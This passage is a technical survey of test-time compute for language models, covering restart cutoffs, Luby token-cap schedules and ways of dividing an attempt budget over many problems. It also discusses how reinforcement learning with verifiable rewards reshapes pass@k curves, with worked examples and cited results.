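| 1,024 tokens | 0% |
| 2,048 | 19% |
| 4,096 | 45% |
| 8,192 | 79% |

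Gemma-4 stayed between 10% and 12% throughout. Ministral-3's results resemble problem B, where a short cutoff stops attempts that would have succeeded. Longer attempts in this range don't fix Gemma-4's failures, and restarting them sooner would save tokens without solving much more. With only four attempts at each cap, results on individual problems are noisy, and 18 of Gemma-4's 40 curves fell at some point as the cap rose.

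Continuing did better than restarting in all nine cases where Bulut could match the token totals exactly, with a median advantage of 31 percentage points. In four other cases, an exact match would have required a fresh attempt of 9,216 tokens, which Bulut had not run. Compared with fresh attempts of 8,192 tokens, continuing did better in two of these cases and tied in the other two.

The matching favors restarts, so in this respect the result is stronger than it looks. Someone deciding at 4,096 tokens has already used those tokens and needs only 1,024 more to continue, compared with 5,120 to restart.

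However, the choice of cases favours continuing. All 13 come from Ministral-3 attempts that were already going well, with at least six of eight continuations from the last cut point succeeding. The result therefore shows that good partial work is worth keeping, but not what to do with an attempt of unknown quality.

Even the good partial work mostly saved tokens rather than making new solutions possible. In 11 of the 13 cases, fresh attempts also succeeded at least three times out of four under one of the caps tried.

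### Attempts that went wrong

In nearly the opposite experiment, Wang and colleagues took incorrect responses, kept the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of each, and had the model continue from there. Accuracy was lower than for fresh attempts, and it fell further as the retained part grew. For most of the incorrect responses, keeping only the first 20% already lowered accuracy substantially.

Some drop in the success rate is inevitable when the attempts being continued were selected because they failed. Suppose half of all attempts take a fatal wrong turn early and the other half succeed 80% of the time, so a fresh attempt succeeds 40% of the time. Five out of six failed attempts contain the wrong turn, so continuing from a failed attempt succeeds only 13% of the time. Continuing from a successful attempt, which never contains the wrong turn, succeeds 80% of the time, and continuing from one chosen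 at random succeeds 40% of the time, the same as starting fresh.

This last equality holds in general. If we stop attempts at random and then let them continue under the same rules and total cap, they must succeed as often as if we had never stopped them. A restart can therefore help only if we can tell bad attempts from good ones. In the solver theory, the only sign is how long the run has lasted. A language model's attempt also produces text, which might contain better signs.

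Chen and colleagues, whose work on thinking traps came up earlier, trained a small model to find the early error in a piece of reasoning, then cut the text just before it and let the original model continue. For a 20-billion-parameter model, 17.5% of continuations from this point reached the right answer, compared with 6.7% when the cut came after the error, where the model was trying to check or repair its work. After cuts at random places, 4.3% did.

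The effect on overall accuracy was smaller. Average accuracy over five sets of maths and science problems rose from 64.5% to 69.1% for an 8-billion-parameter model, but fell from 80.6% to 79.2% for a 120-billion-parameter model. The method also used about 31% more tokens than the ordinary attempts in the comparison, so the gains don't establish that restarting was a better use of tokens than making more attempts. On four of the sets, the 20-billion-parameter model averaged 73.9% when the researchers restarted selectively, but 69.1% when they restarted at every error the small model detected.

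Signs from inside the model can also reflect how hard the problem is rather than how promising the attempt is. Bulut tested a simple classifier on 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. It read the model's internal state after four tokens and predicted whether the attempt would succeed. Given a random success and a random failure, it ranked the success higher 85% of the time. When both came from the same problem, it did so only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The classifier had learned to recognise hard problems, which is useful for deciding which problems to work on but not for predicting whether a fresh attempt at the same problem would do better.

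Later signals might be more informative. There were also small exceptions in Bulut's data. On three of the 22 problems examined in detail, classifiers trained separately for each problem could distinguish successes from failures within four tokens. The model rarely failed on those three problems, so early restarts would have helped little.

A model can also learn to make the decision itself. Wang and colleagues trained models to choose between continuing and starting the problem again. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and, for a restart, the estimated chance of eventually solving the problem from scratch. Training raised the share of responses with a restart from 0.5% to over 30%, and accuracy improved more than with a standard method that generated the same number of tokens in training. Because the reward doesn't depend on how many tokens the model uses, it teaches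 the model to restart whenever a fresh attempt is more likely to succeed, even if continuing would take far fewer tokens.

*Resample the Answer* (Illouz, 2026) examines which parts of a failed reasoning attempt are worth discarding. It uses networks with a few million parameters that solve sudoku and similar puzzles by refining two internal states, one for the answer and one for the reasoning. These networks are not language models. Illouz gave them up to 16 more rounds of computation on the puzzles they had failed, under different rules.

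| Rule for further rounds | Failures recovered, Sudoku-Extreme | Failures recovered, Pencil Puzzle Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | 74% | 16% |
| Continue with a random new answer state | 89% | 34% |
| Restart with a random new answer state | 88% | 40% |

On the sudokus, most failed runs only needed more time. On the other puzzles, more time rarely helped, but replacing the answer state did. Once the answer state was replaced, restarting did about as well as continuing, so keeping the failed run's reasoning state helped almost not at all. Restarting without randomisation recovers no failures, because the network is deterministic and repeats the same run. Illouz's result fits the idea that an early commitment traps an attempt, but a language model's reasoning may contain useful intermediate results that these networks don't have.

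### When partial work is worth keeping

Full restarts are wasteful when a problem has many steps and we can tell which ones have succeeded. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) gives the example of a path of n steps, each of which leads forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise into a dead end. If we save our place after every success, each step takes two tries on average and the whole path takes 2n. If we start again after every dead end, a run completes the path with probability 1/2^n, and the expected total is 2 × (2^n − 1) tries. For a path of ten steps, the expected totals are 20 tries with saving and 2,046 with full restarts.

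In their model, a program can return to any partial solution it has generated and try a different next step. They prove that it only ever needs to store one, the partial solution with the lowest expected remaining cost. The program generates next steps from it until one leads to a partial solution with a lower expected remaining cost, which replaces it. The search tree is therefore a caterpillar, a single path with discarded steps hanging off it. Once the program has found a partial solution that improves on the starting point, it never goes back to the beginning.

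This is compatible with the theory of restarts, though it seems to contradict it, because the two assume different information. A solver's restart policy uses only how long a run has lasted. The caterpillar rule needs the expected remaining work for every partial solution, and a mistaken estimate can make it continue down a dead end. Azarmehr and colleagues show that the rule can be adapted to estimates with independent random errors by repeating the estimates, but that estimates with systematic errors of even a small fixed percentage are not enough in general.

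On the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, a practical version solved 81% of puzzles using an average of 15,300 tokens. An established method that keeps several partial solutions at once solved 74% using 19,200 tokens. The 81% is the better of two runs, so some of the margin may be luck.

Another theoretical paper works out how accurate the checks on partial work have to be. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, consider a task with N steps, where a system retries each step up to R times and keeps the first result that passes a check. Let ρ be the chance that the check rejects a result, and α the chance that a result it accepts is wrong. The whole task then succeeds with probability at least

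[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N.

More retries make ρ^R small but leave α unchanged. For a 100-step task to succeed 95% of the time, this guarantee requires that fewer than about one in 2,000 accepted results be wrong, however many retries the system allows. If the checks are good enough, saving completed steps greatly reduces the number of tries needed. With ρ = 0.5, α = 0.0002 and up to 12 tries per step, Liu and colleagues calculate a success rate above 95% with fewer than 200 tries on average. Without saved work, a single run of 100 steps that each pass half the time would almost never succeed.

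Restarts become useful again when the checks are less accurate. If one accepted result in a hundred is wrong and errors never correct themselves, about 36% of runs through the 100 steps succeed. A reliable checker at the end can reject the others, so the system needs about three full runs on average. Saving good steps within a run therefore works well with restarting when the final check fails.

To measure how much is lost when a single attempt has to get everything right, Liu and colleagues also gave eight reasoning models pairs of maths problems in one prompt and required both answers to be correct. On average, the models solved 8.2% of pairs with one attempt and 33.3% with the largest number tried, 128 for most models. Requiring both answers in the same attempt lowers the chance of success even when the problems are independent. If each problem has a 10% success rate, twenty joint attempts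 have an 18% chance of including one that solves both, while twenty separate attempts at each problem have a 77% chance of solving both.

In a second experiment, four models did better when the prompt included earlier work, but the reason is unclear. They solved the second problem of a pair 36.2% of the time without any material from the first, 57.2% with the first problem's answer in the prompt, and 58.3% with its reasoning as well. The second problem didn't depend on the first, so the earlier mathematics can't have helped. The prompts also had different instructions, which may explain the gain.

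A model can evidently continue a reasoning attempt without much of what it has already written. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) had models reason in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the software deleted everything except the original problem, the first hundred or so tokens and the last 4,000. Existing reasoning models recovered most of their usual performance under this rule without extra training. A small model trained to work this way matched or beat one trained with its full reasoning in view, when reasoning for up to 24,000 tokens. Deleting an early error might also help the model escape it, unless the recent text still relies on the error.

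### A Luby schedule of token caps

If we don't know how long a good attempt takes or how to recognise a bad one, the Luby schedule is the natural candidate. With a unit of 4,000 tokens, the caps on successive attempts are 4,000, 4,000, 8,000, 4,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and so on. The first fifteen attempts use at most 128,000 tokens, split equally among the attempts capped at 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000.

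On problem A, this schedule uses about 28,000 tokens per success, which is not much more than the 20,000 used with the best cutoff and a third of the number used with a fixed cap of 32,000. On problem B, it uses about 331,000, or 3.6 times as many as a fixed cap of 32,000, because it repeatedly runs attempts with caps below 18,000, which never succeed on that problem.

The table shows the chance of at least one success with 128,000 tokens.

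| Policy | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| 32 attempts of 4,000 tokens | 99.9% | 0% |
| 7 attempts of 18,000 | 92% | 92% |
| 4 attempts of 32,000 | 76% | 76% |
| Luby schedule, 15 attempts | 97% | 30% |

The schedule protects against a bad choice of cap, but in this example, if A and B are equally common, it solves 63% of problems while the plain cap of 32,000 solves 76%.

One reason to use a fixed cap rather than a Luby schedule is that the useful range of caps is narrow. If no attempt finishes before 4,000 tokens and none runs beyond 32,000, a fixed cap of 32,000 uses at most eight times as many tokens on average as the best cutoff, because every attempt that could succeed needs at least 4,000. Heavy-tailed solvers sometimes finished after one backtrack and sometimes ran past a million, so a poor cutoff could waste far more computation. A Luby schedule would look more attractive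 for a model whose successful attempts ranged from a few hundred tokens to several hundred thousand.

Running attempts in parallel changes the time they take more than the number of tokens they use. The attempts don't depend on each other, so all fifteen in the schedule can start at once and finish within the time it takes to write 32,000 tokens. Fifteen ordinary attempts with a cap of 32,000 tokens can also start at once. On problem A, at least one of these ordinary attempts succeeds at 4,000 tokens 96% of the time, and on problem B, at least one succeeds at 18,000 tokens 99.5% of the time. If the system then stops the others as soon as one answer passes the check, it uses 60,000 tokens on A and 270,000 on B.

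Plain parallel attempts therefore catch the quick successes and still let the slow ones finish, but they use more tokens. They work less well when quick successes are rare and the other attempts get stuck, which is why Amato and colleagues preferred restarts for robot motion planning.

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have tested a Luby schedule of token caps on a language model. The nearest methods are *BOSS*, which sets the same cap for every generation call, and that of Meir and colleagues, which resets after whole attempts and moves on to another problem.

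Such a test would need only existing attempts. A cap only cuts an attempt short, so the lengths and results of complete attempts are enough to work out what a schedule would have achieved. The collection that Bulut used to test the classifier contains 256 attempts at each of 128 problems, including the failures, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. That is enough to estimate the best cutoff separately for many of the problems and compare it with a single cap for all of them.

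## Dividing a budget of attempts over many problems

A model's chance of solving a problem stays the same after a failed attempt. But if there are other problems to solve, the failure may be a reason to try one of those instead. Meir and colleagues consider a fixed budget of attempts and a pool of problems of unknown difficulty, where the aim is to solve as many different problems as possible. A coding agent working through a list of bug reports has this aim, and so does a safety tester looking for harmful requests that a model will answer.

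The obvious policy, called solving to completion, is to try one problem until the model solves it and then move to the next. Meir and colleagues instead propose Reset-and-Discard, which gives every remaining problem one attempt per round and discards the ones the model solves.

Suppose a large pool contains equal numbers of problems with success probabilities of p = 0.5 and p = 0.001 per attempt. Working on each problem until it is solved takes an average of 2 attempts for an easy problem and 1,000 for a hard one, or 501 attempts per solved problem overall. In the first round of Reset-and-Discard, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.2505, so each solved problem takes about 4 attempts.

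### Why solving to completion slows down

Let T again be the number of attempts that a randomly chosen problem needs, and suppose that P(T > k) is close to A·k^(−α) for large k, with α below 1. Out of n problems, about one needs more than n^(1/α) attempts, and that problem alone takes a large share of the total. Solving n problems therefore takes on the order of n^(1/α) attempts, so t attempts solve on the order of t^α problems. Renewal theory, which deals with sequences of random waiting times, gives the expected number more exactly as

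t^α / (A·Γ(1 − α)·Γ(1 + α)).

With the Beta model of difficulty from earlier (α = 0.5, β = 1), 10,000 attempts solve about 71 problems on average and a million solve about 718, so a hundred times the budget solves only about ten times as many problems. The number solved also depends heavily on luck, because one very hard problem near the front of the queue can use up much of the budget. Its standard deviation stays at about three quarters of the average, however large the budget.

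With an unlimited pool, Reset-and-Discard never has to return to a problem, so every attempt succeeds with probability pass@1, and the number of problems solved grows linearly with the number of attempts for any α. In the same example, pass@1 is 1/3, so 10,000 attempts solve about 3,333 problems and a million solve about 333,333.

If α is above 1, the number of problems solved also grows linearly when solving to completion, but more slowly than with Reset-and-Discard. Solving to completion solves 1/E[1/p] problems per attempt, the harmonic mean of the success rates, while Reset-and-Discard solves E[p], the ordinary mean. The harmonic mean is smaller unless all problems are equally hard.

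### Why one attempt per visit is best

After n failures on a problem, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

E[p(1 − p)^n] / E[(1 − p)^n],

where E averages over the pool. As under the Beta model, this chance falls as n grows, because the model tends to solve the easier problems first. The same holds for any other spread of difficulty. Any policy's success rate is an average of these chances, and the highest is the one for n = 0, a problem that the model hasn't tried yet.

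The cutoff formula from restart theory gives the same answer if each restart draws a new problem. The table shows the formula applied to the pool of easy and hard problems.

| Attempts per visit before moving to a new problem | Attempts per solved problem |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 89 |
| No limit | 501 |

Restart researchers distinguished variation between runs from variation between problems long before language models. *Dynamic Restart Policies* (Kautz, Horvitz and colleagues, 2002) considers runs that take either 10 or 100 steps with equal probability. If chance decides the length afresh on each run, the best cutoff is 10 steps. If the length depends on the problem instead, runs stopped at 10 steps never solve the slow problems, but that cutoff is still best for someone who can switch to a new problem after each failure. They solve a problem every 20 steps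 on average, compared with every 55 without a cutoff.

### When the easy problems run out

In a pool of N problems, n rounds of Reset-and-Discard solve N·pass@n problems on average. Each round gives one attempt to every problem still unsolved, so the expected number of attempts is

N × [1 + (1 − pass@1) + … + (1 − pass@(n − 1))].

The table follows a pool of 500 easy and 500 hard problems, with the same success rates as before.

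| Round | Attempts | Problems solved | Attempts per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 250 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 750 | 125 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 624 | 63 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 529 | 16 | 33 |
| 10 | 496 | 1 | 505 |
| 15 | 493 | 0.5 | 970 |

The first ten rounds solve about 504 problems with 5,977 attempts. Solving to completion would solve about 13 with the same number.

Meir and colleagues' argument that Reset-and-Discard has the higher chance of success at every attempt holds only for an unlimited pool of problems. In this example, where the pool is finite, solving to completion has the higher chance from about the tenth round, because it still has easy problems left. Reset-and-Discard still has at least as high an expected total at every budget. Delaying work on a problem never improves its chance of being solved, so making the most promising attempt first never lowers the expected total.

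Solving every problem in the pool takes about 501,000 attempts under either policy, because the order of the attempts doesn't change how many each problem needs. Reset-and-Discard affects which problems the model solves first but doesn't let it solve any new ones. With only one problem in the pool, the two policies are identical. Reset-and-Discard also doesn't suit someone who cares most about the hard problems, because it gives every solved problem equal weight.

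### Experiments with stored attempts

Meir and colleagues tested the policies by simulation. They ran three models up to 100 times on each of the 164 HumanEval problems and recorded which attempts succeeded. They then repeatedly shuffled the problems and attempts and calculated what each policy would have achieved.

With 164 attempts in total, Llama-3.1-8B solved 63.7% of the problems under Reset-and-Discard and 9.3% under solving to completion. With 820 attempts, the figures were 88.4% and 39.8%. In a separate set of shuffles that varied the number of attempts per visit, one attempt was best at every budget for both Llama models, as the theorem predicts, but its advantage over two soon became small. With 820 attempts, the smaller model solved 88.2% with one attempt per visit, 87.3% with two and 52.2% with eight.

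The third model, gpt-oss-20b, is a reasoning model. At its default reasoning effort, Reset-and-Discard let it solve half of the HumanEval problems with 2.4 times fewer attempts and 4 times fewer output tokens. Tokens fell more than attempts because the method mostly avoids attempts on hard problems, where the model writes more.

The same comparison on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K shows how the advantage disappears once the budget is large enough.

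| Attempts per problem, on average | Llama-3.1-8B, solving to completion | Llama-3.1-8B, Reset-and-Discard | Llama-3.3-70B, solving to completion | Llama-3.3-70B, Reset-and-Discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.6% | 81.3% | 25.1% | 93.2% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 98.1% | 49.6% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 99.0% | 74.4% | 97.3% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

Oddly, the larger model did worse than the smaller one when solving to completion. It left 2.5% of the problems unsolved even at the largest budget, compared with 1.0% for the smaller model, and it used many of its attempts on these few problems.

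Solving to completion has one practical advantage because the computer can process a prompt once and reuse the result for later attempts. Meir and colleagues estimated the effect on GSM8K, assuming that Reset-and-Discard had to process the prompt again for every attempt. With about 11,500 seconds of computing time, the smaller model still solved 95.6% of the problems using Reset-and-Discard, against 50.0% when solving each to completion.

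Showing the model its previous wrong answer before the next attempt helped the larger model under solving to completion, raising its share from 25.1% to 39.9% at one attempt per problem, but made little difference when combined with Reset-and-Discard.

For SWE-bench Lite, Meir and colleagues reused Brown and colleagues' 250 stored runs on each of 266 software issues. Each attempt is a full run of a coding agent, in which the model takes about ten steps. Solving 5% of the issues took 95 attempts with Reset-and-Discard and 3,340 with solving to completion. Solving 25% took 922 attempts with Reset-and-Discard and 16,165 with solving to completion. Across all targets, Reset-and-Discard needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

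These savings are large mainly because solving to completion is a poor policy. Ordinary repeated sampling, which gives every problem the same number of attempts, already avoids getting stuck on the hard ones. Until Reset-and-Discard has solved 25% of the issues, each round still covers at least 75% of them. Sampling in rounds without dropping solved issues would therefore reach 25% with at most 922/0.75, or about 1,230, attempts. Reset-and-Discard saves at most a quarter of the attempts compared with that policy.

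Dropping solved problems saves more attempts when the model solves most of the pool. Under the Beta model with α = 0.5 and β = 1, a hundred rounds solve 91% of the problems. This takes an average of about 17 attempts per problem if solved problems are dropped, compared with 100 under ordinary sampling.

Zuo and Zhu (2025), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, had already compared a method very similar to Reset-and-Discard against dividing attempts equally. Their method gives each unsolved problem K attempts per round and drops a problem when an answer scores above a threshold. With K = 1 and a reliable checker, the two methods are the same. For the same budget, Zuo and Zhu's method improved results over equal division by up to 11.1 percentage points on MATH-500 and 11.2 on LiveCodeBench.

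Several of the models in these experiments are old. Current models would solve most of HumanEval and GSM8K in the first round, leaving few problems to divide the remaining attempts among. The proofs apply to any model, but the number of attempts saved depends on how widely the model's success rates vary across the problems. Checker errors also reduce the advantage at moderate budgets.

### Restart schedules for sets of problems

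Horvitz, Ruan and colleagues (2013, originally 2001), in *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems*, distinguish between solving one instance as fast as possible and solving as many instances as possible in a given time. In the second case, a solver that gives up on a run can restart on a different instance. They also trained a program to predict, from the first 1,000 choices of a run, whether it would take longer than the median. The predictions were right 96% of the time for repeated runs on one Latin square. For single runs on different squares, they were right 72% of the time, compared with 54% without looking at the run.

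Streeter, Golovin and Smith (2007), in *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances*, look for a single restart schedule to use on every instance in a set, when the distribution of running times may differ between instances. Their schedule sets how long each run may last, whereas Reset-and-Discard determines which problem gets the next attempt.

A later paper, *New Techniques for Algorithm Portfolio Design* (Streeter and Smith, 2012), describes a greedy rule for building such a schedule from training instances. At each step, it adds the run that solves the most additional instances per unit of time, on average. The resulting schedule takes at most four times as long as the best possible one, and guaranteeing a better factor is NP-hard. In the online version, the solver must finish each instance before seeing the next, so it can't postpone a hard one.

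The greedy rule could also set token caps for a pool of problems. For example, half the problems in a pool might behave like problem A from the discussion of cutoffs, where 20% of attempts succeed at 4,000 tokens and another 10% at 18,000 tokens. The other half might behave like problem B, where 30% succeed at 18,000 tokens. If each attempt is counted as using its full cap, the rule gives each problem up to four attempts capped at 4,000 tokens, then attempts capped at 18,000 tokens until it is solved.

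The short attempts solve 59% of the A problems, after which long attempts become the better choice. In this example, the schedule reduces token use only slightly, averaging about 54,300 tokens per problem compared with 55,300 for a cap of 18,000 throughout.

### Predicting which problems are worth an attempt

Reset-and-Discard treats all problems alike until they fail. If we know something about their difficulty beforehand, we can do better. Suppose we have to fix the number of attempts for each problem in advance. As *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) notes, increasing the number from k to k + 1 raises the chance of solving the problem by

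p(1 − p)^k.

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, attempt k + 1 adds most to the chance of solving it when p = 1/(k + 1). A tenth attempt, for example, adds 3.9 percentage points for a problem with p = 0.1, but only about 0.1 for one with p = 0.5 or p = 0.001. The first nine attempts have almost certainly solved the easy problem, and the tenth is unlikely to solve the hard one. The best fixed allocation therefore gives most of the extra attempts to problems of intermediate difficulty. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) found this pattern for DeepSeek-V3 on MATH when it calculated the best allocation in hindsight.

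The rule is simpler if we can check each answer before choosing the next problem. Each problem has its own probability p that the next attempt succeeds, so if we knew p for every problem, we would always try the unsolved problem with the highest p.

In practice, we have to estimate p. *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024) trained a predictor of how much each problem would benefit from more computation, and reports using up to 50% less computation with no loss of quality. But *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) found that giving harder problems more attempts, a common approach, works poorly when most problems are hard. Even with the true success rates, the best published rule of this kind achieved at most 13% of the possible gain on hard workloads.

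Bae also tested Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible success rates for each problem, draws one at random from each range, and tries the problem with the highest draw. When the starting ranges came from a related model's past results on the same problems, Thompson sampling raised the share solved on the hardest workload from 14% to 27%. Without such information, no policy Bae tested did better than taking the problems in turn. This agrees with the proof for Reset-and-Discard, since problems that look alike at the start differ only in how often they have failed.

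The predicted order of difficulty has to be fairly accurate. For the policies tested, the gain disappeared when the correlation between the predicted and true order fell to somewhere between 0.55 and 0.3. Low-compute predictions from the text of a problem barely reached that level for the weakest models.

The gain from dividing a budget unevenly depends on how much the problems differ. Bae's *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (2026) examines neural networks that generate many random routes through a set of cities and keep the shortest. On maps like those in training, the best allocation reduced the excess route length by at most 2.5% compared with an equal division. When half the maps had clustered cities, the reduction was 12% to 13% for the two networks that did worse on clustered maps, and almost zero for the third.

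Bae also warns that researchers overstate the gain if they choose an allocation and measure its benefit on the same noisy curves, estimated by reshuffling stored attempts. Meir and colleagues reshuffle stored attempts too, but they avoid this problem because they fix their rule in advance, independently of the data.

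## How training for reasoning changes the pass@k curve

Training for reasoning changes the success rates that earlier sections treated as fixed, and it changes them more on some problems than on others. It raises pass@1, often by a lot, but in several studies the base model (the model before this training) solves more problems when both models get enough attempts.

The training is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, called RLVR, for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The model makes a group of attempts at each practice problem, often eight, and a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then changes the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. GRPO, a widely used method, weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard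 deviation. With one success in eight, the success has a weight of about 2.6 and each failure −0.38. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model's success rate on it can still change, because the same parameters are used for every problem. As training makes the approaches that work on easier problems more likely, an unusual approach that would have solved this one can become rarer.

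Suppose a base model has p = 0.1 on every problem, and training raises p to 0.9 on half of them and lowers it to 0.001 on the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 6 | 47% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 82% |

The base model leads from the seventh attempt onward because p is near zero for half of the trained model's problems but for none of the base model's.

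The same thing happens when difficulty varies smoothly. If the base model's success rates follow a Beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 9, and training changes both parameters to 0.25, pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%. But the share of problems with a success rate below 0.001 also rises, from 0.9% to 9.6%. The density near zero determines the exponent of the pass@k curve, so the exponent falls from 1 to 0.25. The base model has the higher pass@k from k = 37 onward, and after 1,000 attempts it has failed to solve 0.9% of the problems, compared with 8.7% for the trained model.

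### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such crossings in real models. For maths, they used six test sets, from GSM8K to the AIME competition, to compare Qwen2.5 models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. They made similar comparisons for programming and for maths problems with pictures, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

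The trained models had higher pass@k at k = 1, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than the trained one at k = 128. Training changed the 7-billion-parameter model's success rates on Minerva much as in the worked example. More problems had success rates near 1 and more had no successes, while fewer had rates of 0.1 or 0.2.

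Yue and colleagues also trained models themselves, using six algorithms. As training went on, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% and pass@256 fell. The choice of algorithm made little difference. The trained models' less varied output explains part of the drop in pass@256, but raising a trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's reversed only a little of it.

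They conclude that this kind of training makes the model quicker to find solutions that the base model could already produce, without adding new ones. The best evidence is that the base model also solved almost all the AIME problems that its trained version solved. They also show that the base model assigns fairly high probability to the trained model's reasoning, but they checked this on only two problems. Whether a base model "could already produce" a solution is a matter of degree, because it gives nearly any text some tiny probability. In practice, what matters is how many attempts it needs.

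*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), a later study of arithmetic, similarly concludes that RLVR changes the distribution of final outputs rather than the model's internal representations of reasoning errors.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A maths checker usually checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as a success, and the chance of getting one grows with the number of attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

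Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that correct answers reached through faulty reasoning inflate the base model's pass@k. They counted an attempt as a success only if its answer was correct and another language model judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

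They also explain why rewarding only correct answers should improve reasoning. Suppose half of the attempts on a problem use correct reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half use faulty reasoning and reach it 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.55, so attempts with correct reasoning score 0.35 above it on average, and those with faulty reasoning 0.35 below. Training then favours correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer.

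Guessing probably explains some, but not all, of the crossing on maths problems with short answers. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning by hand for GSM8K problems with success rates below 5%. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with valid reasoning at least once. The trained model had also solved 25, 23 of them with valid reasoning at least once. Their curves also crossed on programming problems, where it is very hard to guess a program that passes every test. However, Wen and colleagues cite a group whose trained model improved on its base model at up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems.

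### Problems gained and problems lost

If pass@256 falls during training, more problems stopped being solvable than became solvable, but some may still have become solvable. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set and tracked the test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable.

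A few of the gains may be luck, since a problem with p = 0.002 goes unsolved in 256 attempts 60% of the time. A second experiment is more convincing. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder test sets. (GRPO's weights would be zero here, so they used a rule that makes the failed attempts less likely and so leaves more probability for everything else.)

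To explain the losses, they calculate how much a small increase in p adds to pass@k for one problem. The rate is

k(1 − p)^(k−1).

At k = 256 this is 256 for a problem with p close to zero, about 20 at p = 0.01 and practically zero at p = 1/8. Further improvement on a problem with even one success in its group of eight will therefore probably not raise pass@256. Yet ordinary training focuses mostly on such problems, and each update further concentrates the model's output on the solutions it already produces most often. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the practice problems, average pass@1 on two test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

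*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) examines problems that models stop solving after training. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, a group of eight contains no success 92.3% of the time. Training therefore does little to reinforce the model's rare solutions, while updates from other problems can shift it away from them. If this explains the losses, they should occur mainly on problems that the base model solves rarely, but not almost never. In a set of 3,000 problems, training did lower pass@256 by 39 points among those with p between about 0.002 and 0.1. This breakdown may be unreliable, because the paper reports 654 lost problems in this range but only 201 overall.

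Both papers propose a remedy. Zhou has the base model attempt each problem eight times and, if every attempt fails, replaces the usual training on that problem with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Yuan and colleagues give most of the weight to problems with few or no successes and skip the rest. Each cell in the table gives pass@1 followed by pass@256.

| Test set | Base model | GRPO | Modified training |
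|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (Zhou) | 10.2%, 69.1% | 25.1%, 68.3% | 29.0%, 73.0% |
| MATH-500 (Yuan and colleagues) | 64.5%, 96.2% | 77.5%, 93.0% | 75.6%, 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 (Yuan and colleagues) | 7.4%, 53.3% | 10.8%, 46.7% | 9.9%, 63.3% |

The 10-point gain over the base model on AIME 2025 is only three problems, because the test has 30. Stopping training early also helped in one of Zhou's runs, where pass@1 was the same after 300 updates as after 1,000, but pass@256 was 1.8 points higher after 300.

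### Bringing in solutions from outside

If a model never solves a problem, reinforcement learning has no success to reinforce, but a stronger model can supply a correct solution. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had five models attempt each practice problem 256 times. For each model, they picked 20 problems it solved rarely or never, trained it on a stronger model's worked solutions to them, and continued with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. After three such rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points higher than in the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points.

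This shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves, though much of the gain may come from the teacher model. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained directly on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model along the whole pass@k curve.

Training can also make the curve steeper. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) studies a linear model that learns from noisy examples, where the exponent of the unsolved share can be calculated exactly. The exponent is the smaller of a fixed number, which depends on how noisy the hardest examples are, and a number that grows as the model's own errors shrink. More training therefore raises the exponent until it reaches the limit set by the noise. The linear model has no equivalent of losing rare solutions, so the result doesn't contradict the crossings,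 but it shows that the effect on the exponent depends on the kind of training.

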